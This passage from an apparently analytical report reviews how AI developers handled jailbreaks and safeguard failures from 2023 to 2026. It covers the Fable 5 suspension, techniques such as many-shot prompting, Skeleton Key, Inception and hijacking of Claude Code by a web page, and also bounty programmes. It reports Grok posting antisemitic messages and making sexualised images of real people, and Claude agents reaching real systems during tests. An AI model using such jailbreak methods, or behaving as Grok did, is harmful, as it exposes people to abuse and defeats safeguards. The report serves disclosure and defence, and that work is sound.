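To narrow them, the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. On August 7, Anthropic reported that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could then get help understanding lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus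 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

The cybersecurity safeguards followed on September 1, with the release of Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to its decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, but not exploit development, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

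Anthropic reports that the classifier is somewhat more accurate. It interferes less with secure coding, incident response and repairs to known flaws, although it still blocks more of this work than Opus 5's classifier does. It also caught essentially every harmful example in Anthropic's own test set, which is reassuring, but a test this easy can't detect a small loss of protection. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, so it is unclear how many of the extra blocks added in June remain.

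The new rules still forbid searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software when they keep the source code private. An attacker is more likely than a defender to have only the compiled version. But since September, any user can ask for much of what Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak to get in June. This supports the view that the behaviour was fairly mild. It doesn't prove that Anthropic could safely have allowed it in June, because attackers' other tools had also improved by September.

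Some customers had grown impatient by then. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The shutdown also affected people who had never heard of the jailbreak. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that a foreign government had switched the model off while researchers, companies and hospitals in the UK were studying or testing it. Bracy quotes a lawyer who now advises companies to plan for losing access to their AI models.

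### Lessons for other developers

There is no public evidence that anyone used Amazon's technique to cause harm before June 12, and nobody can tell whether the shutdown prevented any later attacks. The case is also a poor guide to how a government would treat another company, given the earlier disputes, the suspicions about China and the personal friction that Axios describes.

One lesson is to arrange an independent severity test before an incident. Anthropic and the officials mostly agreed that Amazon's technique worked, but disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other public models by the evening of the shutdown, but officials heard the result from the company whose product was at risk. They might have taken it more seriously from CAISI or another tester with access to all the models. An agreed severity scale would also have helped, but Anthropic had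 not yet published the CJS scale.

Developers should also prepare a way to contain an exploit without withdrawing the model. Anthropic already had a system for sending requests to Opus 4.8, and could in principle have sent all requests involving code there for a few days while it investigated. Programmers would have hated this, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. It might not have satisfied officials who were also worried about China, and it was no longer enough once the order arrived, because the order restricted access to the model for any purpose. A developer can only make a credible offer like this within 90 minutes if it has already built and tested the switch.

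Anthropic might also have had less difficulty that Friday if it had been the one to tell the government about the report. Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure recommends, but the finding reached the White House within two days of the launch, through a conversation about something else. Officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive before they heard Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

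A developer that tightens its safeguards in a hurry needs a plan for loosening them. Anthropic had the stricter classifier ready in less than three weeks, but programmers waited another two months for substantial relief from its false positives. If developers measured false positives from the first day and published the figure alongside the block rate, it would be easier to tell when a fix does more harm than good.

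## Other documented cases, 2023 to 2026

Most other public cases caused less disruption than the suspension of Fable 5 and are less well documented. They can still be compared by who found each flaw, whom the finder told, what the developer changed and how quickly. It is harder to tell whether a fix kept working, because few people test it after news coverage ends.

### Advance notice in 2023 and 2024

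The oldest cases involve long-outdated models, so they are useful mainly as precedents for telling others about a flaw before publishing it.

In July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found an unusual instruction that made ChatGPT stop conversing normally and output text it had memorised in training, including real people's contact details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that about $200 worth of queries produced over 10,000 different memorised passages. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, on November 28.

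ChatGPT soon began to block the instruction. The researchers had warned that this would stop the exploit without fixing the weakness, since the model would still contain the memorised text. In January 2024, about two months after the first block, security staff at Dropbox who were looking for variants found that a slightly altered instruction still worked, and OpenAI blocked that one too.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that Anthropic's own researchers found. The attack fills a very long prompt with invented examples of a model giving harmful answers. It worked on models from several companies, and worked better with more examples. Anthropic briefed other developers in confidence and began protecting its own systems before it published the paper in April 2024.

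This attack fills one prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges, and its fixes were measured. Further training only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. Adding warning text around the user's prompt worked much better, cutting the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. Most reminders achieve far less, and the difference may be that so many invented exchanges are easy to recognise. The test did not include an attacker trying to get around the warning. Later that year the technique became one of the six families in the rapid-response benchmark.

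In June 2024, Microsoft published Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that gets a model to relax its own rules. In Microsoft's tests that spring, it worked on seven models from six companies. Microsoft told the other companies about it before publishing, added detection to the filters it sells to customers, and updated its Copilot assistants. It didn't publish success rates from before or after these changes, so outsiders can't tell how well they worked.

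In all three cases, some of the people who found the exploit worked at large AI companies and knew whom to contact at the others. Someone working alone may struggle to reach even one developer.

### Two jailbreaks that worked on many services

In late 2024, the researcher Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak that exploited ChatGPT's confusion about dates. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, which cites BleepingComputer, Kuszmar contacted OpenAI shortly after the discovery and was referred to Bugcrowd, an outside platform for reporting flaws. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16 and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) 45 days later, on January 30.

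When CERT/CC staff tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway. This happened several times in a row. One safeguard evidently detected the request but didn't stop the answer. A developer may be able to fix a fault like that without retraining anything, by properly connecting the safeguard to the part of the system that produces answers. The note describes the jailbreak as mitigated but doesn't explain what OpenAI changed or report a test of the change.

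Kuszmar next reported a jailbreak called Inception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published on April 25 as note VU#667211, covers Inception and a second technique, reported by Jacob Liddle, which gets a model to discuss how it should not answer. Inception worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's technique worked on all of them except Meta AI. Both techniques worked with almost the same wording on each service they affected.

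The companies got different amounts of warning. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, 50 days before publication. It notified Meta on March 18 and X, which offers Grok, on April 8, only 17 days before publication. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't record a notification to Microsoft. This is a weakness of handling a shared flaw one vendor at a time, because the technique becomes public for everyone on the same day and the last company notified has the least time to prepare.

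CERT/CC says that various vendors provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But its list of vendor responses contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, and gives the status of every other company as unknown. Some vendors may have replied informally, but readers can't tell which services changed, when they changed, or whether the same prompts failed afterwards.

The note includes DeepSeek's service among those on which both jailbreaks work, but the vendor list marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first. In a March 27 statement, DeepSeek accepted that the finding was a "traditional jailbreak attack" but denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture. The example had apparently included what looked like leaked internal settings, and DeepSeek concluded that the model had made them up. It promised only to keep improving its protections. "Not Affected"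 here seems to mean that DeepSeek saw nothing to patch, rather than that the jailbreak failed.

DeepSeek may have been right about the settings, but a developer can't safely assume that surprising output is invented. *URGENT* describes a case in which ChatGPT, during normal use, gave someone what looked like another person's files, including health information. OpenAI later confirmed that the data was real. The report was hard to assess at first because models so easily produce convincing inventions. Unlike an outside finder, the developer can compare such output with its own records.

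CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own but was more concerned that both worked across so many systems. CERT/CC's data record for the note has no CVE number or CVSS score, so a company that tracks flaws by CVE number would not have found it. Other new attacks on AI systems were also drawing attention, and The Hacker News listed three from the preceding months.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic fixed Inception

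Kuszmar (2026) gave his own account in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in July. He wrote that his exploits worked on nearly all major language models and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. According to AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), the article opens with a Darth Vader character in the video game Fortnite explaining how to count cards and make napalm. The anecdote illustrates how a model's weaknesses can reach products whose operators may never have received the original report.

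On December 5, 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a more specific complaint. The Greek technology site doesn't name the researcher in its opening account, but it links to the IEEE Spectrum article and calls the jailbreak Inception, Kuszmar's name for it. According to the site, he had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. He also said that Anthropic had not answered his messages.

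Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. The claim comes from one person, and the report doesn't establish which Claude model he tested, how often the prompts worked or how useful the answers were. The earlier findings included recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on a plant for enriching uranium. These vary widely in how much they would help a reader. Petrol bombs are simple and widely understood, while an answer about enrichment could be anything from a textbook summary to something much more dangerous.

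If the claim is correct, Anthropic may have fixed the model it was selling in 2025 and lost the fix in a later one. New models can behave worse than old ones. In a test by the security company SplxAI, cited by The Hacker News, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic or allow misuse with the same system prompt. Alternatively, Anthropic may have blocked the technique only for the most dangerous subjects, or closed the report without changing anything.

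Whichever explanation is right, Anthropic could have caught this by rerunning the reported prompts on each new model. A developer may decide that a petrol-bomb recipe is too minor to justify more false positives, but it would then be misleading to tell the finder that the issue was "resolved" rather than "accepted as low risk".

Kuszmar reportedly argues that even a basic blocklist would have caught identical prompts. That is a fair criticism of this particular lapse, but a blocklist is only containment, so blocking those prompts would not have shown that Anthropic had solved the problem.

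The complaint also connects the jailbreak to Claude agents that entered outside computer systems. The connection looks weak if the complaint means the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those, Claude was taking part in hacking tests and had been told it was in a simulation, but a contractor had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. The tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so nobody needed a jailbreak.

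### Grok's posts in July 2025

Two failures of Grok, xAI's chatbot, happened largely in public on the social network X. xAI had to choose among the same measures as a developer responding to a sophisticated jailbreak, although neither failure depended on one.

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. X deleted posts, and xAI stopped Grok from replying in text while it investigated. xAI also removed a line from Grok's published system prompt that instructed the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The companies took these steps less than a day after the posts began to attract wide attention.

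On July 12, xAI blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours, rather than the deleted line that many observers had blamed. The old instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people, so it repeated users' extremist views. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system. If its account is correct, editing only the publicly visible line would have left the main cause in place. Switching off the replies before looking for the cause was therefore sensible.

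Problems continued after the fix. On July 15, xAI changed the instructions of its new model, Grok 4, after the model searched the web for its own name and picked up a joke about the Hitler posts. Grok 4 had also been looking up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering questions on disputed topics. If a model can search the web, news about an incident can enter its answers, so a developer has to test the repaired system with search switched on.

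xAI had also been through a similar incident only two months earlier. In May 2025, it blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt for Grok's unprompted remarks about South African politics. It promised to publish its prompts, review changes more carefully and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Publishing the prompts helped outsiders spot the July edit, but the other promises did not prevent the July posts.

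### Sexualised images at the start of 2026

The second Grok failure lasted much longer. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in little or no clothing. Many posted the request under someone's picture. Some of the images showed children.

xAI and X imposed their main restrictions in this order:

- In the first days of January, X warned that it would remove illegal images and suspend the accounts of people who made them.
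- On January 9, it limited image requests made through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. Other routes, including Grok's separate app, stayed open to people who did not pay.
- On January 14, it announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing for all users on X, including subscribers. It would also block such images by country where they were illegal.

The first measure took effect after the harm, when the person in the photograph might already have seen it spread. The second reduced the number of users and made them easier to identify, but paying customers could still do the same thing. Only the third dealt with the behaviour itself, and by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation.

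The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from December 29, or roughly 270,000 a day. The group is a long-standing critic of X, and its definition of "sexualised" affects the number. Even if the true figure were a tenth of this estimate, each day of delay would have meant about 27,000 more images.

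xAI could have switched off edits to photographs of people on the first day, then restored harmless ones after building a better filter. Users would have lost a popular feature for a week or two. It had already shown in July that it could stop Grok's text replies within a day. The technical obstacle therefore looks small, and the difference probably lies in how seriously the company took the problem at first.

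The January restrictions also had gaps. Reporters soon found that Grok's separate app would still produce some of the images X had promised to block. Restricting one product does little if users can get the same images from the same model in another. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still sometimes sexualised photographs even when told that the subject had not consented.

### Agent flaws fixed within a business day

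Developers have fixed some flaws in AI agents, which act on a user's computer or accounts, much more quickly. In July 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

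Microsoft took about four months to patch EchoLeak. The two cases differ in complexity, so comparing them reveals little about the two companies. OpenAI's speed is plausible because the attack relied on ordinary software flaws as well as the hijacking, so engineers could stop it by fixing the software. The agent may still have been open to hijacking afterward, but a hijacker would have been able to do less.

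A fix of this kind can work at several companies at once. Willison describes a 2026 attack that exposed the private reasoning some models produce before they answer. The finders reported it to the providers, all of which acknowledged the report, and the finders could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards. This is better evidence than the providers' word alone, because the finders had a working attack and no product to defend, but it covers only the attacks they had reported.

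Developers sometimes decide that a reported exploit needs no fix. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a web page could hijack Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, when a user asked it to summarise the page. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. He paraphrased the company as saying that the mode he had attacked relied on a best-effort classifier that did not guarantee security. Rehberger advises running such agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access.

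Anthropic's position is defensible, because a classifier will miss some attacks and isolation limits the damage from all of them. But it leaves users to set up the isolation themselves, and many of them chose the more automatic mode to avoid thinking about each step. A developer that relies on isolation instead of fixing a flaw should at least make isolation the default or warn users of the risk where they switch the mode on.

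### The cases side by side

| Case | Finder | Who heard before the public | Change and speed | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT training data, 2023 | Outside researchers | OpenAI, 90 days before | Blocked the instruction around the time of publication | A variant worked about two months later |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Anthropic | Other developers, date not public | Warning text cut success from 61% to 2% in one test | No public follow-up on the live service |
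| Skeleton Key, 2024 | Microsoft | Other affected developers, date not public | New detection and product updates by publication | No published measurement |
| ChatGPT date confusion, 2025 | Kuszmar | OpenAI, 45 days before through CERT/CC | Unspecified mitigation by publication | No published test |
| Inception and a second jailbreak, 2025 | Kuszmar and Liddle | Seven companies, 17 to 50 days before | Unspecified changes at some companies | Kuszmar says Inception still worked on Claude in 2026 |
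| Grok's posts, 2025 | Users of X | Nobody | Text replies off within a day, cause explained in four days | New prompt edits a week later |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | OpenAI, about two months before | Fixed within one business day | No later failure reported |
| Grok images, 2026 | Users of X | Nobody | Partial limit after about two weeks, wider block five days later | Reporters found gaps |
| Hidden reasoning, 2026 | Outside researchers | Model providers | Timing not public | The same attacks stopped working |
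| Claude Code, 2026 | Rehberger | Anthropic | None | Not applicable |

The fastest repairs involved ordinary software flaws or something the developer could switch off. That fits the experiments on fixes, but the cases in the table are too few and varied to establish a rule. The repair times are also measured from different starting points. OpenAI's one business day runs from a report, while the two weeks for Grok's images run from the misuse.

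Advance notice also did not guarantee a lasting fix. OpenAI had 90 days to deal with the training-data attack before it was published, but a variant still worked soon afterward. The finder of an exploit may have no way to check what the developer does during an embargo.

### Quiet fixes and unnoticed misuse

These cases are not a random sample of incidents. A jailbreak enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone decides to publish it. Outsiders usually don't hear about a flaw that a developer finds through its own logs and fixes the same day. They also don't hear about a jailbreak that a criminal uses carefully without ever getting caught.

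The bug bounty company 0DIN tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. It reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the suspension cut the Fable test short. Only Amazon's finding led to a public crisis. 0DIN sells security services and benefits if companies worry about jailbreaks, and it counts bypasses without showing how much harm each could do. Even so, there were clearly many more working techniques than public cases.

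Unnoticed incidents are harder to count, even for a developer with full records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during hacking tests, and found three. It missed a fourth, from January, because the search left out some relevant transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as serious. These incidents occurred in the company's own tests and were not jailbreaks. Misuse would be much easier to miss if a customer disguised each request and the service deleted its logs after 30 days.

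Gaps in the public record can make a developer look slower or faster than it is. Suppose a developer learns of 100 jailbreaks in a year, fixes 80 within a day and takes a month over the other 20. Finders who lose patience publish half of the slow cases, while only one in twenty of the quick ones becomes public. The public record then contains 10 slow cases and 4 quick ones, so about 71% of the publicly known fixes are slow, compared with 20% of all fixes. If the developer instead publicises its quick fixes and uses confidentiality terms to keep finders of the slow ones quiet, it will look faster than it is.

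Retests have a similar bias, since they rarely make the news unless the old jailbreak still works. The variants and gaps in the table therefore can't show what share of fixes fail. But they show that a fix may fail against a slightly changed jailbreak, or on another product that uses the same model, which is enough reason to test for both.

More case reports would not remove these biases if companies and finders kept choosing which ones to publish. Developers could instead publish how many working jailbreaks they learned of, how they learned of them, how long containment typically took, and what share worked again when retested six months later. They could do this without describing any technique. Even complete figures would leave out attacks that nobody noticed, but outsiders could check whether the famous cases are typical.

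## Reporting channels and bug bounties

Many of the people who found the exploits in these cases worked at large AI companies or had CERT/CC contact the developers for them. Everyone else depends on the channels that developers offer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed those channels in August 2026 and concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both know the subject from experience but also have an interest in better terms for testers.

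### Which developers accept jailbreak reports

The table combines their review with the companies' own pages and an earlier survey of vendors.

| Developer | Paid route for jailbreaks | Unpaid route |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, email address for others |
| OpenAI | Private bounty for biology | Separate channel for problems with its models |
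| Google DeepMind | None | Feedback buttons in its products |
| Meta | None | None identified |
| SpaceXAI | None | Email address |

Anthropic's general bounty policy, published in May 2026, excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who act in good faith. It wrote those promises for security flaws, so someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that they apply. Still, Barton-Cooper and Gleave go slightly too far when they write that no safe way to report exists outside the bounties.

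A reporting address is also of little use if nobody answers. A contact file on the website of xAI, now SpaceXAI, lists its safety team's email address for jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. The company may have read the email and fixed the jailbreak without replying, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know.

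In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear, separate fix. The bounty covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, provided they work at least 50% of the time. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent would only just have qualified. An injection that works 20% of the time would not qualify, although an attacker who tried it on five people would have about a 67% chance of hijacking at least one agent (1 − 0.8⁵).

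The exclusions at Google and Meta date from at least 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* recorded that Google's programme left out jailbreaks and that Meta's covered only privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. The institute's summer 2026 safety index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, so that grade evidently depends on much more than whether a company accepts jailbreak reports.

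### What 264 vendors' policies cover

The leading developers are fairly typical of the industry. Piao and colleagues found that 48 of the 264 AI vendors they studied mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, and all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of that. Vendors seem to accept reports of an AI flaw more readily when it causes a kind of harm that their security staff already handle.

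Vendors most often excluded AI flaws on the grounds that the finder couldn't demonstrate a security impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Some also said the results were hard to reproduce. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for stolen data, but a jailbroken model could also help the user harm people outside the session.

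A policy that doesn't mention jailbreaks may still cover them. The programming tool Cursor didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it had patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Another ten vendors ran private programmes whose scope outsiders can't see. The survey ended in August 2025, so it excludes Google's October 2025 programme and everything Anthropic and OpenAI have started since.

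Policies that mention AI tend to offer researchers better terms. About 65% of them gave a response time, compared with 31% of the others, and 67% offered some legal protection, compared with 18%. Legal protection matters because searching for a jailbreak usually involves asking the model for things the developer's usage rules forbid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this protection may not apply where the policy excludes jailbreaks.

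Many products run on another company's model. Someone who jailbreaks a shopping assistant may not know who made the underlying model, and the shop may be unable to fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors of such products either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer so that finders can report to it directly.

### Anthropic's bounties

Paying outsiders for jailbreaks is a recent practice. In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic then began testing one with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties. Anthropic invited researchers to attack an unreleased safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk subject such as biological weapons.

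The 183 participants spent over 3,000 hours on this bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but they were attacking the early classifier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Their failure showed that very strict classifiers can withstand a lot of skilled effort, but not that a classifier people would tolerate in daily use would do as well.

Anthropic then made the classifiers much less strict and invited the public to attack them from February 3 to 10, 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the contest, in which 339 participants tried to get past eight levels on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They held over 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000. The looser classifiers probably explain part of the difference from the first bounty, but the new participants may also have brought new ideas.

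Later in 2025, Anthropic ran another bounty for updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on weapons topics. The company ran it as part of its preparation for ASL-3 safeguards.

The cyber programme that Anthropic announced as Fable 5 returned to service pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other affected companies. The programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt as a cyber risk, and it publishes its system prompts itself.

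Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic offered these terms because the government had just suspended its model, and the timing supports that. They want the same terms for biology. Safety is also a reason to be stricter in biology, since a single leaked answer may do serious damage. That justifies keeping the answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a finder should need permission to warn another developer.

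### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has concentrated its jailbreak rewards on biology. In each of the first three rounds below, a tester had to find one prompt that, starting from a fresh chat, would get a model to answer every question in a set.

| Announced | Model or product | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
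| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | Not stated | $50,000 |

For the July 2025 round, OpenAI (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 and added the condition that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation. Requiring a single prompt makes the results easy to judge and focuses testers on the most reusable attacks, but it excludes methods that build up over a conversation, at least for the top reward.

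The third round was narrower still, because testers could use GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. A jailbreak that worked only in ordinary ChatGPT would have been out of scope. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27.

In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward and turned these rounds into a continuing private programme with rolling applications. This partly answers the complaint that bounties close after a month or two, leaving people who find exploits later with nowhere to report them. Applicants still have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement.

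When OpenAI announced the continuing programme, it did not say how many people had taken part in earlier rounds, how many jailbreaks they had reported or whether anyone had won the top reward. The company may have raised the reward because nobody could win it, because too few good testers applied, or because a biological jailbreak of a stronger model is worth more to it.

### Whether the rewards are large enough

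Even $50,000 may be modest pay for this work. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final 2026 classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If OpenAI's safeguards took that much combined effort to break, the reward would average at most $29 an hour across all testers, and most of them would earn nothing. A salaried researcher may be happy to take part for the credit, but the confidentiality terms limit the credit too.

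Smaller rewards can still attract many reports if the tasks are easier. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program, coordinates the disclosure of flaws in many companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting its weights. 0DIN collects many ordinary jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI's bounty is meant for the few that could do exceptional harm.

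Piao and colleagues found little agreement on how much to pay for reports of AI flaws. Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for these flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other security flaws, nine usually paid more, and four paid less. The figures cover all AI flaws, including those that allow data theft, so they don't show what companies would pay for jailbreaks alone.

### What it means when nobody finds anything

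A bounty that ends without a winner may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that few capable people tried. The number of hours helps to distinguish the two. Suppose testers would find one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average, and every hour is equally productive. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−*T*/1000):

| Hours of testing | Chance of finding nothing |
|---|---|
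| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

Under this assumption, the 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's launch are only weak evidence that finding one takes much longer than 1,000 hours. The 3,000 hours on the 2024 prototype are much better evidence, but they come from a system that was too strict to use.

The results of testing depend on who does it as well as how many hours they spend. Paid outsiders found no universal jailbreak in the third of Anthropic's 2026 classifier systems, but experts outside that programme did. A bounty can accumulate thousands of hours and still miss attacks known to the people with the best methods, if those people refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement or prefer to sell what they find.

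A large number of reports could also have several causes, such as weak safeguards, generous rewards or good publicity. Developers could make these records more useful by publishing how many people took part, how long they spent and how many reports were valid, none of which reveals a technique. Bounty records still wouldn't measure how often criminals succeed, because criminals don't report their attempts.

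### The dispute over confidentiality

The private bounties have broad confidentiality terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. Neither restriction has an end date.

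Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that developers have a good reason for some secrecy. If someone publishes a working method before the developer has fixed the flaw, others can use it immediately. Secrecy can be useful even after a fix, because a slightly changed version of the method may still work, as with the ChatGPT training-data attack.

The objection to permanent silence is that it also hides how long the developer takes to fix a jailbreak. A tester who reports a universal jailbreak and finds it still working six months later can't say so publicly without permission, so policymakers and customers can't tell which developers fix jailbreaks quickly. The developer loses nothing by being slow, at least until someone outside the bounty finds the same jailbreak.

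A confidentiality agreement can also delay warnings to other companies, because participants may not know whether they are allowed to give them. Anthropic's policy for ordinary security flaws explicitly lets researchers report similar flaws elsewhere. It also lets Anthropic share details of the reports it receives with third parties. A developer with a similar right to share jailbreak reports could warn its competitors itself, but the finder would have to trust it to do so.

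Some researchers would rather not take part on these terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and has read Amazon's report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News raised similar objections to the GPT-5.5 bounty and complained that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their reports. At least one commenter said that biology was within their area of interest and that the agreement was a lot to ask, though forum comments are not a measure of how many good testers stay away.

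Developers themselves also grade the reports, often by criteria they don't publish. Although Gleave's organisation has personal contacts at many developers, they still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of lawsuits may make this worse, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. That is possible, but they offer no direct evidence that it explains any company's silence, and an emailed report leaves a record even if the company doesn't reply.

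Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise that keeps only the prompts and harmful answers secret in the long run, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They also want companies to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. The compromise seems reasonable, though it should also let the finder say how long the fix took. The waiting period before finders can publish would need some flexibility, since even a general description can help attackers if close variants still work.

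### Pliny's choices

The jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator often publishes techniques but withheld one in July 2026. The month before, Anthropic had rejected Pliny's claim to have broken Fable 5. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Pliny's posts about Fable 5 included screenshots on cyber and chemistry topics, the general methods used and what Pliny described as the model's internal system prompt.

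Publishing an exploit lets others check whether it works, puts pressure on the developer and builds the finder's reputation, but it also gives attackers the method. Pliny's June posts seem to have given outsiders too little detail to tell whether the jailbreak was real, but may have given attackers a starting point. Withholding the July technique avoided that risk, but outsiders then had to trust Pliny's claim that it worked, as they have to trust a developer's claim to have fixed a problem.

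A trusted third party could have helped in both cases by testing the technique privately and publishing only the result. Without one, the outcome depends on one person's decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that people who find jailbreaks and lose patience with the official channels will publish them to get attention or force a quick fix, or sell them to criminals.

### Sharing between developers

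Developers can also warn one another directly. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process, modelled on coordinated disclosure in software, for sharing significant risks and ways to reduce them. The main existing channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

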